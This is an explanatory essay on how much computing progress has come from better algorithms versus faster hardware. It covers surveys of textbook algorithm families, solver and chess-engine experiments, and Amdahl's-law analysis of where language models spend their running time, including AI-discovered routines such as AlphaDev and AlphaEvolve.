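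The average is not much help, though, to somebody who needs one particular problem solved. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expect software and algorithms to provide much of the growth in computer performance as transistors stop shrinking, but they call these gains "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

### Fewer discoveries since the 1970s

In the 1970s, researchers founded 23 of the families and improved about a third of those that already existed. By the 2010s, the share improved in a decade had fallen to 7%. Sherry and Thompson suggest several possible reasons: many algorithms may already be as good as they can be, the easy discoveries may be gone, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

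Liu tested the first of these by collecting lower bounds for the same 113 families, such as the N log N bound for comparison sorting. She found that 64% had already reached their bound and another 15% had only a small gap left. Matrix chain multiplication reached its bound in 1981, though the proof came a decade later. Only four families could still improve by as much as a move from exponential to polynomial time.

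An optimal algorithm can still be very slow. In 22 of the families, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of stops), the best known algorithm takes more than polynomial time, and Liu's lower bound implies that any algorithm must. Most of these bounds assume that P does not equal NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have no polynomial-time solution even though a computer can check a proposed answer quickly.

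Two other bounds in Liu's list relied on a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. It implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced AI-made disproofs of the weaker one. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's disproof came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. One of the two bounds concerned sequence alignment, which counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one string, such as a stretch of DNA, into another. Researchers have had an N^2 method since 1968, and in 2015 two teams proved that it was essentially optimal if the strong hypothesis held. Without that hypothesis, the best bound in Liu's list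 is N log N. For strings of a million letters, this allows a speedup of up to 50,000-fold, though the loss of the older bound does not itself provide a faster method. Liu's overall figure hardly changes, since the two affected families make up less than 2% of the total.

The second affected problem, maximum flow, is to find how much can move through a network from one end to the other. It also suggests that optimality is only part of the explanation. According to MIT News, researchers found a better algorithm once or twice a year for decades. Progress then slowed until a team from MIT, Yale and the University of Southern California made the first improvement in ten years. Since a better algorithm was still possible during that decade, either improvements must have become harder to find or fewer people were looking.

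Liu warns that textbook problems are unusually well studied, so other problems may have more room for improvement. Algorithms in a newer field could still improve as much as sorting has since 1940.

### Constant factors and memory

The survey's yearly rates would be too high if better growth rates usually came with larger constant factors. Only 11% of the papers reported full step counts, so Sherry and Thompson worked out others from the published procedures. Counting sort, for example, makes four passes over its data, so it takes 4N steps. They obtained counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and including the constants barely changed the gains. In families that moved from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

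The check is reassuring, but it is least complete for complicated algorithms, which tend to have large constants and whose steps are hardest to count. Sherry and Thompson give the example of fast matrix multiplication. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors, because the constants were so large.

Counting steps also means assuming that every memory access takes the same time, although for many problems memory access takes up most of the running time. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey to 118 families and found that in nearly 80% of them, no new algorithm had slowed the growth of memory use with problem size. Many had little to gain, since 84% need working memory at most proportional to N. But about 12% need N^2 or a higher power. At N^2, a problem with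 64,000 items fills 32 gigabytes of memory, and one with a million items needs 8 terabytes. For these families, a speedup calculated at a billion items is therefore only theoretical.

### Exact answers and learned ones

Statistics and machine learning is one of the survey's 11 subfields, and Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithmic gains have been especially important there because the datasets are so large. Their data can support this only for exact procedures. The survey covers only precisely stated problems with a guaranteed correct answer, which excludes tasks such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph. It would also exclude translation, conversation and most other uses of neural networks.

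It also leaves out parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors, as AI training does. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. But dividing the work finishes the job sooner without reducing the total amount of work, so the speedup still requires buying more processors.

Approximate algorithms, which accept some error in exchange for speed, are closer to what AI does. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) looked for them across the same 118 problems. Some gains were enormous. Solving one travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, whereas a method that takes about N^3 steps guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Others were modest. When finding the shortest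 paths between all pairs of points in a simple network, accepting answers up to two links too long makes the calculation about 27 times faster than the usual N^3 methods for 10,000 points, according to the published formulas.

Approximation lowered the asymptotic complexity of about a fifth of the problems, but 85% to 90% showed no noticeable speedup at any of the sizes and error levels that Li and colleagues tried. This is largely because most of the problems had no suitable approximate algorithm. Nobody had published one for 60 of them, in some cases because the answer is yes or no and cannot be approximated, and another 30 had none that suited the analysis. Roughly half of the remaining 28 became noticeably faster. According to Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page, an earlier thesis from the group also found minimal gains in about half of the problems that had both exact and approximate algorithms.

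Li and colleagues are sceptical about deep learning. A neural network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations per step. Complexity theorists have shown that some problems cannot be solved exactly within any such fixed limit, so a network can only approximate their solutions. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems have approximations with guarantees, many of the functions that networks learn will also lack guarantees, and may be less robust than the algorithms they replace.

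This argument is reasonable for reliability but weaker for usefulness. A guarantee has to cover the worst possible input, but programmers have relied on Quicksort for decades despite its slow worst case, because the inputs that cause it are rare. A learned method can likewise succeed on typical inputs, though neither survey measures how often that happens. The limits do apply to AI when it has to be right every time. One example is the set cover problem, which includes finding the fewest fire stations that together reach every district of a city. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method, whether written by a programmer or learned by a neural network, can guarantee an answer within a fixed multiple of the best one for cities of every size.

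## How much of the progress in chess, optimisation and simulation came from software?

Researchers measure the progress of a chess engine or an airline's scheduling program by timing the whole program, or by counting the problems it solves or the games it wins. They can't just compare step counts, because such a program combines dozens of algorithms with many rules of thumb. In the best-known measurement of this kind, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported in 2010 that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

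### Where the 43,000 comes from

The council took its example from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. It was a linear program, a problem of finding the cheapest mix of quantities when the cost and every requirement are weighted sums of those quantities. An early linear program was to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. *Solving Linear Programs* (Grötschel, 2013) reports that the first exact solution took 120 person-days on desk calculators in 1947. The diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than an economist's earlier estimate.

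The 43,000 figure seems to have come from Robert Bixby, founder of the company behind the CPLEX solver, whose slides Grötschel's lecture borrows from. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on this model, using a Pentium 4 computer, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. According to the slides, the algorithm was George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, so the gain seems to have come from many refinements of one old method.

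The software factor was therefore measured, but on only one model. The 82-year figure seems to have been calculated, because 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is almost exactly 82 years. Probably no computer in 1988 had enough memory for the model. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study from 1999, eleven years later, whose machine could handle at most about 1.7 million variables.

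Bixby's broader figures for linear programming, which Grötschel also reproduces, are a 3,300-fold speedup from algorithms and a 1,600-fold speedup from machines between 1988 and 2004. Algorithms still contributed more, but by a factor of about two instead of 43. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thought it very likely that Grötschel had chosen the planning model to show a large speedup.

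A single example can be very misleading, because speedups vary widely between models. Koch and colleagues ran nine models with solvers from around 2001 on a computer of that period, then with modern solvers on a modern computer. Hardware and software together made one model 33 times faster to run and another 43,725 times faster.

### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms. She collected the records she could find in six fields. She warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, so she trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards.

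Measured progress in solving satisfiability (SAT) problems varies with the problems chosen. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true, a task that arises in checking chip designs, for example. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by 19% a year. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, and those that had taken less than one second by 9%. One researcher later collected problems to illustrate fast progress, including one whose solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, on unspecified hardware.

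When computers double in speed every two years, solving time falls by 29% a year. A fall of 19% a year is therefore equivalent to about 60% as many doublings. Grace's summary gives a lower figure for SAT, about 10% a year, which would be equivalent to about 30% as many doublings.

Chess engines gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Grace attributes roughly half of the gain to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy. An older study suggests that each doubling of processor speed adds about 77 points, at least for weaker engines, while a change of test computers in 2008 implies only 0 to 30. If speed doubled every two years, hardware could account for anywhere from 0 to about 39 of the 50 points gained each year.

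In Go, programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and hardware again seems to account for about half of that improvement. These records end in 2013, before neural networks changed computer Go.

Factoring records grew by about 5.5 digits a year. But the computing used to set them had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace could not say how much of the progress came from better methods.

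The evidence on physics simulation comes from a 2004 report that argued for more spending on such simulations. In simulations of magnetic fusion, software contributed about as much to progress as hardware. In models of magnetic materials, hardware improved performance by a factor of 1,000 between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms improved it by a factor of ten million. Both examples probably show unusually fast progress.

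Mixed integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to a route. The solvers Grace looked at roughly doubled in speed every year on the same computer. She notes that this field, too, attracted attention because of its gains.

In machine learning, she found that gains in accuracy were mostly shrinking. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence reached 90% accuracy in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. She could not compare such percentages directly with hardware speed.

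Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this range "with low confidence". That caution seems fair, because only four of the six domains allow a comparison with hardware, and in two of these, physics and mixed integer programming, people had chosen the examples because they showed progress. A later review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also finds that software has contributed roughly as much as hardware across computer science, though some fields have stagnated.

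### Swapping the old and new parts

Grace suggested running old programs on modern machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, and also ran new solvers on an old computer, a 1999 Pentium III. They searched for old solvers, whose source code had often disappeared. They gave each solver 15 minutes on each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved by three old and three new solvers.

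| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer solved 94 problems, while old software on the new computer solved 80. The lead is small, and it disappears if we count every problem that at least one solver in each group could solve, since both groups then reach 124.

Individual programs also differed widely from the averages. With twenty years of hardware progress, the 1996 solver Grasp went from solving 73 problems to 76, while the 2003 solver siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, the 2019 competition winner, was the best solver on the new computer, but on the old one it solved 77 problems, the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

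*Measuring hardware overhang* tested how far one could slow down Stockfish 8, a chess engine rated about 3,400 in 2019, before it fell to the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. It reached his level at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994. With modern software, IBM would not have needed a supercomputer. The gap between old and modern software is equivalent to about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. It shrinks on even slower machines, which can do little with any algorithm.

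The reverse test is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6 played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer and lost them all. Without draws, the Elo gap between two players is 400 × log10(wins ÷ losses), which is infinite here because Stockfish never lost. The result shows that Rebel was much weaker, but not how much more computing it would have needed to match Stockfish.

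For optimisation, Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain by running the same old code on a Pentium III and on a 2018-era desktop processor. The newer processor was about 20 times faster on average, with gains of 16 to 47 times among linear programs. To measure the software gain, they compared old and new solvers on the newer machine, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. The table compares their results with the earlier figures. Its last column shows how many times software speed doubled for each doubling of hardware speed. On this measure, Grace's range would be 0.5 to 1.0.

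| Problems | Period | Hardware | Software | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planning model | 1988–2003 | 1,000 times | 43,000 times | 1.5 |
| Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 1,600 times | 3,300 times | 1.1 |
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 20 times | 9 times | 0.7 |
| Mixed integer programs | 2001–2020 | 20 times | 50 times | 1.3 |

Optimisation is thus at or above the top of Grace's range, except for linear programming since 2001. Koch and colleagues think they have considerably underestimated the software gains, because modern solvers can finish many problems in seconds that old ones could not solve in a reasonable time. But developers have tuned their solvers to the public test problems, so results on those problems overstate the improvement.

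Most of the gain in mixed integer programming comes from searching less. A solver first ignores the requirement that some variables be whole numbers and solves the resulting linear program. If the answer calls for 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 and another with at least 4, solves both, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best answer so far. Modern solvers simplify the problem first and add constraints, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. On one of Koch and colleagues' models, the old solver needed 687,056 branches and the new one 915. The model that became 43,725 times faster to solve went from 28,354 branches to one.

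### The size of the software gain depends on the counting

Even on fixed hardware, two measurements of the same software's progress can differ widely. Bixby finds a 29,530-fold speedup in mixed integer programming between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. According to Koch and colleagues, Lodi compared the same two versions and found an average speedup of 67.9-fold.

Time limits probably explain much of the difference. The 1991 version could solve only 15% of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds. If the new version takes 3,000 seconds on a model that the old version couldn't solve in that time, a direct comparison would show at most a tenfold speedup, even if the old version would have needed a century. Bixby multiplied the gains between consecutive versions, which are closer in ability. The direct figure is therefore too low, but the multiplied figure may not hold for any particular model.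 *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* finds a doubling every 13 months over 21 years on a similar set of problems, and also warns that the result is sensitive to the time limit.

The hardware factor is just as uncertain. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a 780,000-fold software gain since 1991 by a 570,000-fold hardware gain since 1993 to get a speedup of about 450 billion. These figures make the two contributions almost equal. Bixby, however, estimates that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine. He puts the software gain at 1.1 million-fold, which implies a hardware gain of only about 2,800-fold. The two software estimates are close, so whether software or hardware contributed more depends almost entirely on which hardware figure is used.

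### Splitting the credit for a joint gain

When hardware and software speedups multiply, there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. In the council's example, hardware alone would have cut 82 years to 30 days, software alone would have cut it to about 17 hours, and both together cut it to one minute. Counting how many times each doubled the speed divides the credit fairly as long as the software speedup is the same on every machine, but it often varies between machines.

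In the SAT experiment, the new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, so about half of the gain appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer. The test set may explain part of this, since a modest speedup can bring many problems of similar difficulty under the time limit at once. But the weak results of MapleSat19 on the Pentium III suggest that some new methods also need newer hardware to perform well.

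An algorithm with a large constant factor helps only when a computer can handle inputs above its crossover size. Suppose an old method takes N^2 steps and a new one takes 1,000N, so the crossover size is 1,000 items. A slow computer that has time for 100,000 steps can handle 316 items with the old method but only 100 with the new one. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle 10,000 items with the old method and 100,000 with the new one. The new method would therefore look worse in a test on the slow computer, even though it allows problems ten times larger on the fast one.

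Memory can have the same effect. *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025), a hobbyist's test, finds that Stockfish 17.1 would play at a superhuman level even if it examined only about 100 positions a second. A 286 processor from the 1980s might manage that speed, but the computer would have far too little memory for the engine's neural network.

The shares of speedup due to software and hardware also change as a problem goes from unsolved to easy. Koch and colleagues observe that an unsolved problem almost always first becomes solvable because of a new algorithm. Software and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the problem is easy, after which nearly all further speedup comes from hardware. Software's measured share will therefore be larger on a test set full of recently solved problems than on one full of old, easy problems.

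Some methods become attractive only with a different kind of chip. Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many calculations at once and work best on dense tables of numbers, whereas the tables in linear programs consist mostly of zeros. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used GPUs in 2020. Researchers have since built solvers around simpler steps that suit these chips, including *cuPDLP-C* (2023) and *cuPDLPx* (2025). The *cuPDLP-C* tests ran the new method on an Nvidia H100 and conventional solvers on a desktop processor, so any difference in time reflects both the method and a far more expensive chip. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the gain in mixed integer programming since the early 2000s at between a thousand-fold and a million-fold, but does not separate the effects of software and hardware.

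A similar combination produced the jump in image recognition that Grace recorded at the end of her survey. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's group reached an error rate of about 15% in a competition where everyone else had about 25%. In an email that Grace reprints, the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed this to a very efficient GPU implementation of a well-established method, which let the group train a model in about a week and try many variations.

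### Why would algorithms improve about as fast as chips?

Hardware and algorithms seemed to improve at rates within a factor of two of each other. In 2013 Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, called this a coincidence that needed explaining, because huge companies make chips using economies of scale and close coordination, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy each other.

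Hanson considered four explanations. One was that both technologies are digital and so easier to reason about formally, but he pointed out that many other digital technologies have grown more slowly. Another was that engineers in both fields benefit from better software tools. Hanson doubted this because descriptions of the two fields give tools little weight. A commenter disagreed, crediting specialised programming languages and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Koch and colleagues found that better compilers had little effect on the speed of solvers, though better languages may have helped people write more ambitious solvers.

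The third possibility was that better algorithms drive hardware progress, but Hanson had heard no account that matched this. He preferred the reverse explanation, that faster chips drive progress in algorithms by letting researchers test more ideas or use known methods with high overhead.

The swapping experiments count against overhead as the main explanation. If the new methods had needed faster chips, they would do badly on old ones. But the new SAT solvers solved 94 problems on the 1999 computer, while solvers from that time solved 53, and modern chess software would have been far stronger than its rivals on the home computers of the 1990s. Mixed integer programming did have a backlog of known ideas. Ralph Gomory published on cutting planes in 1957, but commercial solvers adopted them widely only around 1998. Bixby's estimate that a modern solver would do very well on a 1991 machine suggests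 that something other than slow chips caused much of that delay.

Faster hardware may still help researchers find better methods. Developers often test a change to a chess engine by playing thousands of games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1994. So a program can run well on an old machine even if nobody could have developed it on one.

Hanson's theory led him to predict that parallel algorithms should keep improving while sequential ones slow down, because chips had nearly stopped getting faster at doing one thing after another but were still getting better at doing many things at once. The new GPU solvers fit this prediction. Linear programming fits less well, because faster hardware did not bring a matching gain in algorithms. Grötschel reports little progress in linear programming after 2004, although Koch and colleagues found that even the old sequential code ran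 about 20 times faster on the computers of 2020 than on those of 2001.

Hanson also concluded that governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research, since better algorithms would follow anyway, and that self-improving algorithms were less likely to produce huge gains. Both conclusions depend on a close link between the rates of hardware and algorithm progress, and the evidence for that link is weak. The rates match only on average, across a few fields that people chose to measure partly because they had improved. In the wider survey of textbook problems, rates of algorithm progress varied enormously, even though every algorithm family could use the same hardware.

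## Why does a faster sort do so little for AI as a whole?

A new algorithm usually speeds up only one of the 113 algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson surveyed, whereas a new processor could speed up all of them. How much a new algorithm helps a larger program depends on how much of the running time goes to the operation it improves, and AI programs usually spend very little of their time sorting.

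### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, whose paper *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) concerned machines with many processors. Suppose an operation takes a share p of a program's running time, and engineers make it s times faster. The rest of the program still takes 1 − p of the old time, and the operation now takes p/s, so

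overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If sorting takes 1% of a program's running time, even an infinitely fast sort would cut the total by only 1%, a speedup of 1.01. Replacing an N^2 sort of a million items with one that is 50,000 times faster would give almost the same result.

If matrix multiplication takes 90% of the running time and becomes 1.2 times faster, the program runs in 0.1 + 0.9/1.2 = 0.85 of its old time, making it about 1.18 times faster. This modest improvement saves 15 times as much time as the perfect sort.

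Repeating the same improvement helps less each time. If matrix multiplication starts at 90% of the running time, doubling its speed makes the program 1.82 times faster. The second doubling makes the program 1.69 times faster than it was after the first, and the third makes it 1.53 times faster again, leaving matrix multiplication at only 53% of the running time. No number of doublings can make the program ten times faster than it was originally. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts "diminishing returns" for such gains, and this is one way they can arise.

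Amdahl's law assumes the job is fixed. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people give faster computers larger jobs. An operation's share of the running time can then grow or shrink, as happened recently with an operation closely related to sorting.

### Where a language model's time goes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer performs matrix multiplication, which multiplies these lists by large tables of learned numbers called weights. The layers also perform attention, which calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one.

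During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the program then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) timed this process for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on eight AMD chips. Matrix multiplication took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. The paper's diagram of the model lists about twenty operations, none of which is a sort.

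*PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown for running a finished model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on four Nvidia A100 chips. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time.

| Operation | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 72.7% | 65.1% |
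| Attention | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| Combining results across chips | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Normalisation and activation functions | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Everything else | 0.9% | 6.7% |

Any sorting falls under "everything else". Even if that row were all sorting, an infinitely fast sort would make the model read about 1% faster and write about 7% faster.

Matrix multiplication would look even more dominant if we counted arithmetic operations instead of time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) found that it accounted for 99.8% of the arithmetic in training a layer of BERT, an early Google language model, but only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of the arithmetic took 39% of the time, because the chip spent much longer fetching the numbers than calculating with them. Ivanov and colleagues rearranged the program to move less data, which made training the whole model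 1.19 times faster without changing what it calculated.

The 90% share in the worked example is therefore high. With a 61% share, making matrix multiplication 1.2 times faster would make the layer only 1.11 times faster.

### Where language models do sort

Programs that run language models often use sorting to choose the next token. The model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the program picks a token at random, favouring those with high scores. To avoid absurd choices, it often considers only the k highest-scoring tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a set total (top-p sampling). According to *Qrita* (2026), programs typically do this by sorting the entire vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, which is an inefficient use of a graphics chip.

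Sorting still takes little time in ordinary use. In tests with Llama 3 8B on a single A100, *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports 25.4 milliseconds per token when the program takes the highest score and 26.3 with top-p sampling, which is 3.5% slower. A full sort of a 32,000-token vocabulary took less than 0.3 milliseconds, or about 1% of a step. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large, so sorting it may take longer, but even an instant sort could recover at most the 3.5%.

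Choosing a token can take a much larger share of the time on a busy system. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of over 10% of generation time on one chip, and 20% to 38% when several chips share a model and have to collect each other's scores. Most of this time goes to moving data. The paper's method adds a particular kind of random noise to each score and takes the highest result, which selects every token with exactly the right probability. The system then has to pass on only the best candidate from each part of the vocabulary, which cut the time per token by up to 10%. The methods used for comparison did not sort either, so the saving did not come from faster sorting.

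Many recent models also rank items inside their layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. *SonicMoE* (2025) finds that the standard selection routine can take about 40% of the router's computation time, though the router does only a small part of the model's work. *SonicMoE* replaces that routine with one that uses bitonic sort, a method from 1968. Bitonic sort makes more comparisons than merge sort, and the number grows faster with the list's length N, as N(log N)^2. But it makes them in a fixed pattern, so a chip can do many at once, which matters more than the growth rate on the short lists that a router handles.

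Sorting hardly matters except when prompts are very long. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows as N^2 for a prompt of N tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention quickly scores each earlier token for relevance, and the main attention step then uses only the k highest-scoring ones. But scoring every earlier token and finding the top k still takes work that grows as N^2.

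In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) timed two models that use this method on prompts of a million tokens. Scoring and selection took 53% of the reading time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% on GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. On GLM-5.3, selecting the top k alone took nearly twice as long as attention, or about a fifth of the total time. It took this long even though finding the top k is easier than a full sort, since the rest can stay in any order.

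The proposed method groups similar tokens, compares each new token with one representative of each group, and then scores only the tokens in the most promising groups. With it, the models read prompts 1.3 to 1.8 times faster but missed some tokens that a full search would have chosen. By Amdahl's law, eliminating scoring and selection would have made DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 2.1 times faster and GLM-5.3 about 2.4 times faster.

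Selection became the bottleneck partly because DeepSeek had greatly reduced the computation needed for attention. Both sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models use a ranking step to avoid a larger amount of other work. The ranking can therefore save far more time than it takes, but a faster ranking method can save at most the time spent on ranking.

### When AI improves the routines

Google DeepMind has built two AI systems that search for faster versions of basic routines. One of them, AlphaDev, treats writing a sorting program as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. It earns points when the program sorts correctly and runs fast. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that AlphaDev's programs sorted three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program, and five items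 in 42 instead of 46. For four items, AlphaDev matched the human record of 28.

One of the savings comes at a point in the three-item program where the human version calculates the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A and B is enough.

The new routines are part of a standard C++ library that millions of programmers use. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports a gain of up to 70% on short lists but about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. Long sorts call the short routines many times, but a list of 250,000 items needs about 18 rounds of halving, and a routine for three to five items can replace only the last two or so. Even if that routine took no time, the whole sort would be only about 11% shorter. If sorting takes 1% of an AI program's time, a sort that is 1.7% faster saves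 about 1/6,000 of the program's total time.

Even the gain on short lists depends on how it is measured. In timings published by Mankowitz and colleagues, AlphaDev's routines for sorting lists of up to three, four or five items took 4% to 6% less time than the human versions. The search method is more general than the routines it produces. It also found a faster hashing routine, which computes a short code for looking up data, and a routine for decoding numbers that took a third as long as the human version, but each required a separate search.

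The later system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. It has worked on operations that matter much more to AI than sorting does. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that it made an important matrix multiplication routine in the Gemini language models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the original training time. Matrix multiplication as a whole probably takes far more, but a large model uses many such routines for matrices of different shapes, and improving one may not speed up the others.

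AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, by up to 32.5%. On the Qwen breakdown above, a gain of that size would save about 2% of the time spent reading and 4% of the time spent writing. AlphaEvolve also improved the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide. That saving is small, but it applies to whatever Google is running. Small gains can still justify the investment, since saving 1% on a billion dollars of computing is worth $10 million.

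By 2026, some of the reported gains were much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and that Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and use of its learned models of atomic forces about fourfold. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed requires changes to code that takes up at least half of the running time, and a fourfold gain requires changes to at least three quarters, so tuning one minor routine could not have produced either. Google had probably already optimised Gemini far more thoroughly than these companies had optimised their models, which left less for AlphaEvolve to improve.

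Others have taken up the approach for narrower jobs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to calculations on encrypted data that run on Google's AI chips. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) covers a contest in writing graphics-chip routines with language models, where one task was the scoring and top-k selection step in DeepSeek's sparse attention. If AI can produce such routines easily enough, it matters less that each one is narrow, because developers can improve a hundred instead of one, though the total saving still cannot exceed the time those hundred routines take.

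### Better chips don't help every program

The contrast with hardware was clearest when nearly every program ran on the same kind of processor. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this period is ending. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. At 10% a year, it takes more than seven years to double, compared with 21 months for recent AI chips.

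Thompson and Spanuth compare processors to electric motors. In 1917, an American company sold an $11.50 universal home motor that could drive various hand-operated appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Universal motors did not improve fast enough to suit every job, so manufacturers went back to building a different motor into each appliance. General-purpose processors, by contrast, improved so quickly for decades that a specialised chip soon lost its advantage. Once that improvement slowed, specialised chips became worth designing.

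A specialised chip gains speed by giving up flexibility. Its designers can use the space this frees for many small processors working side by side, and arrange the flow of data to suit one kind of calculation. A program gains little from such a chip if each step depends on the last, which is the problem Amdahl's original argument addressed. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, an unlimited number of processors can make it at most 20 times faster. Thompson and Spanuth expect a "fast lane" of programs that suit the new chips and a "slow lane" of programs left on general-purpose processors.

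Hardware gains are uneven within AI too. The BERT measurements came from chips with special circuits for matrix multiplication. These circuits made the multiplication so fast that simple operations with hardly any arithmetic took more than a third of the time, and faster circuits of the same kind would not have sped up those operations. In the Llama 3 tests, the largest part of the gap between the chips' theoretical and actual speed arose because power management kept them below their maximum clock frequency.

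Chips being specialised matters less for AI, though, than for computing in general. Researchers have built modern AI around methods that suit these chips, such as the neural network Hinton's group used to win an image recognition contest in 2012. A better AI chip now speeds up most of the work in nearly every large neural network, whatever its purpose, while a faster sorting routine speeds up far less of it.

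### Better training methods help with every skill

Software can have an equally broad effect if it improves the learning procedure itself. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A faster sort or matrix routine shortens only part of each step. A method that reaches the same ability in 20% fewer steps makes training 1.25 times faster, whatever operations each step contains. Because the speedup applies to all of training, p in Amdahl's formula is 1.

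Such a gain also improves many skills at once, because a language model learns to translate, write programs and answer questions in the same training run. Researchers don't have to discover a better algorithm for each skill.

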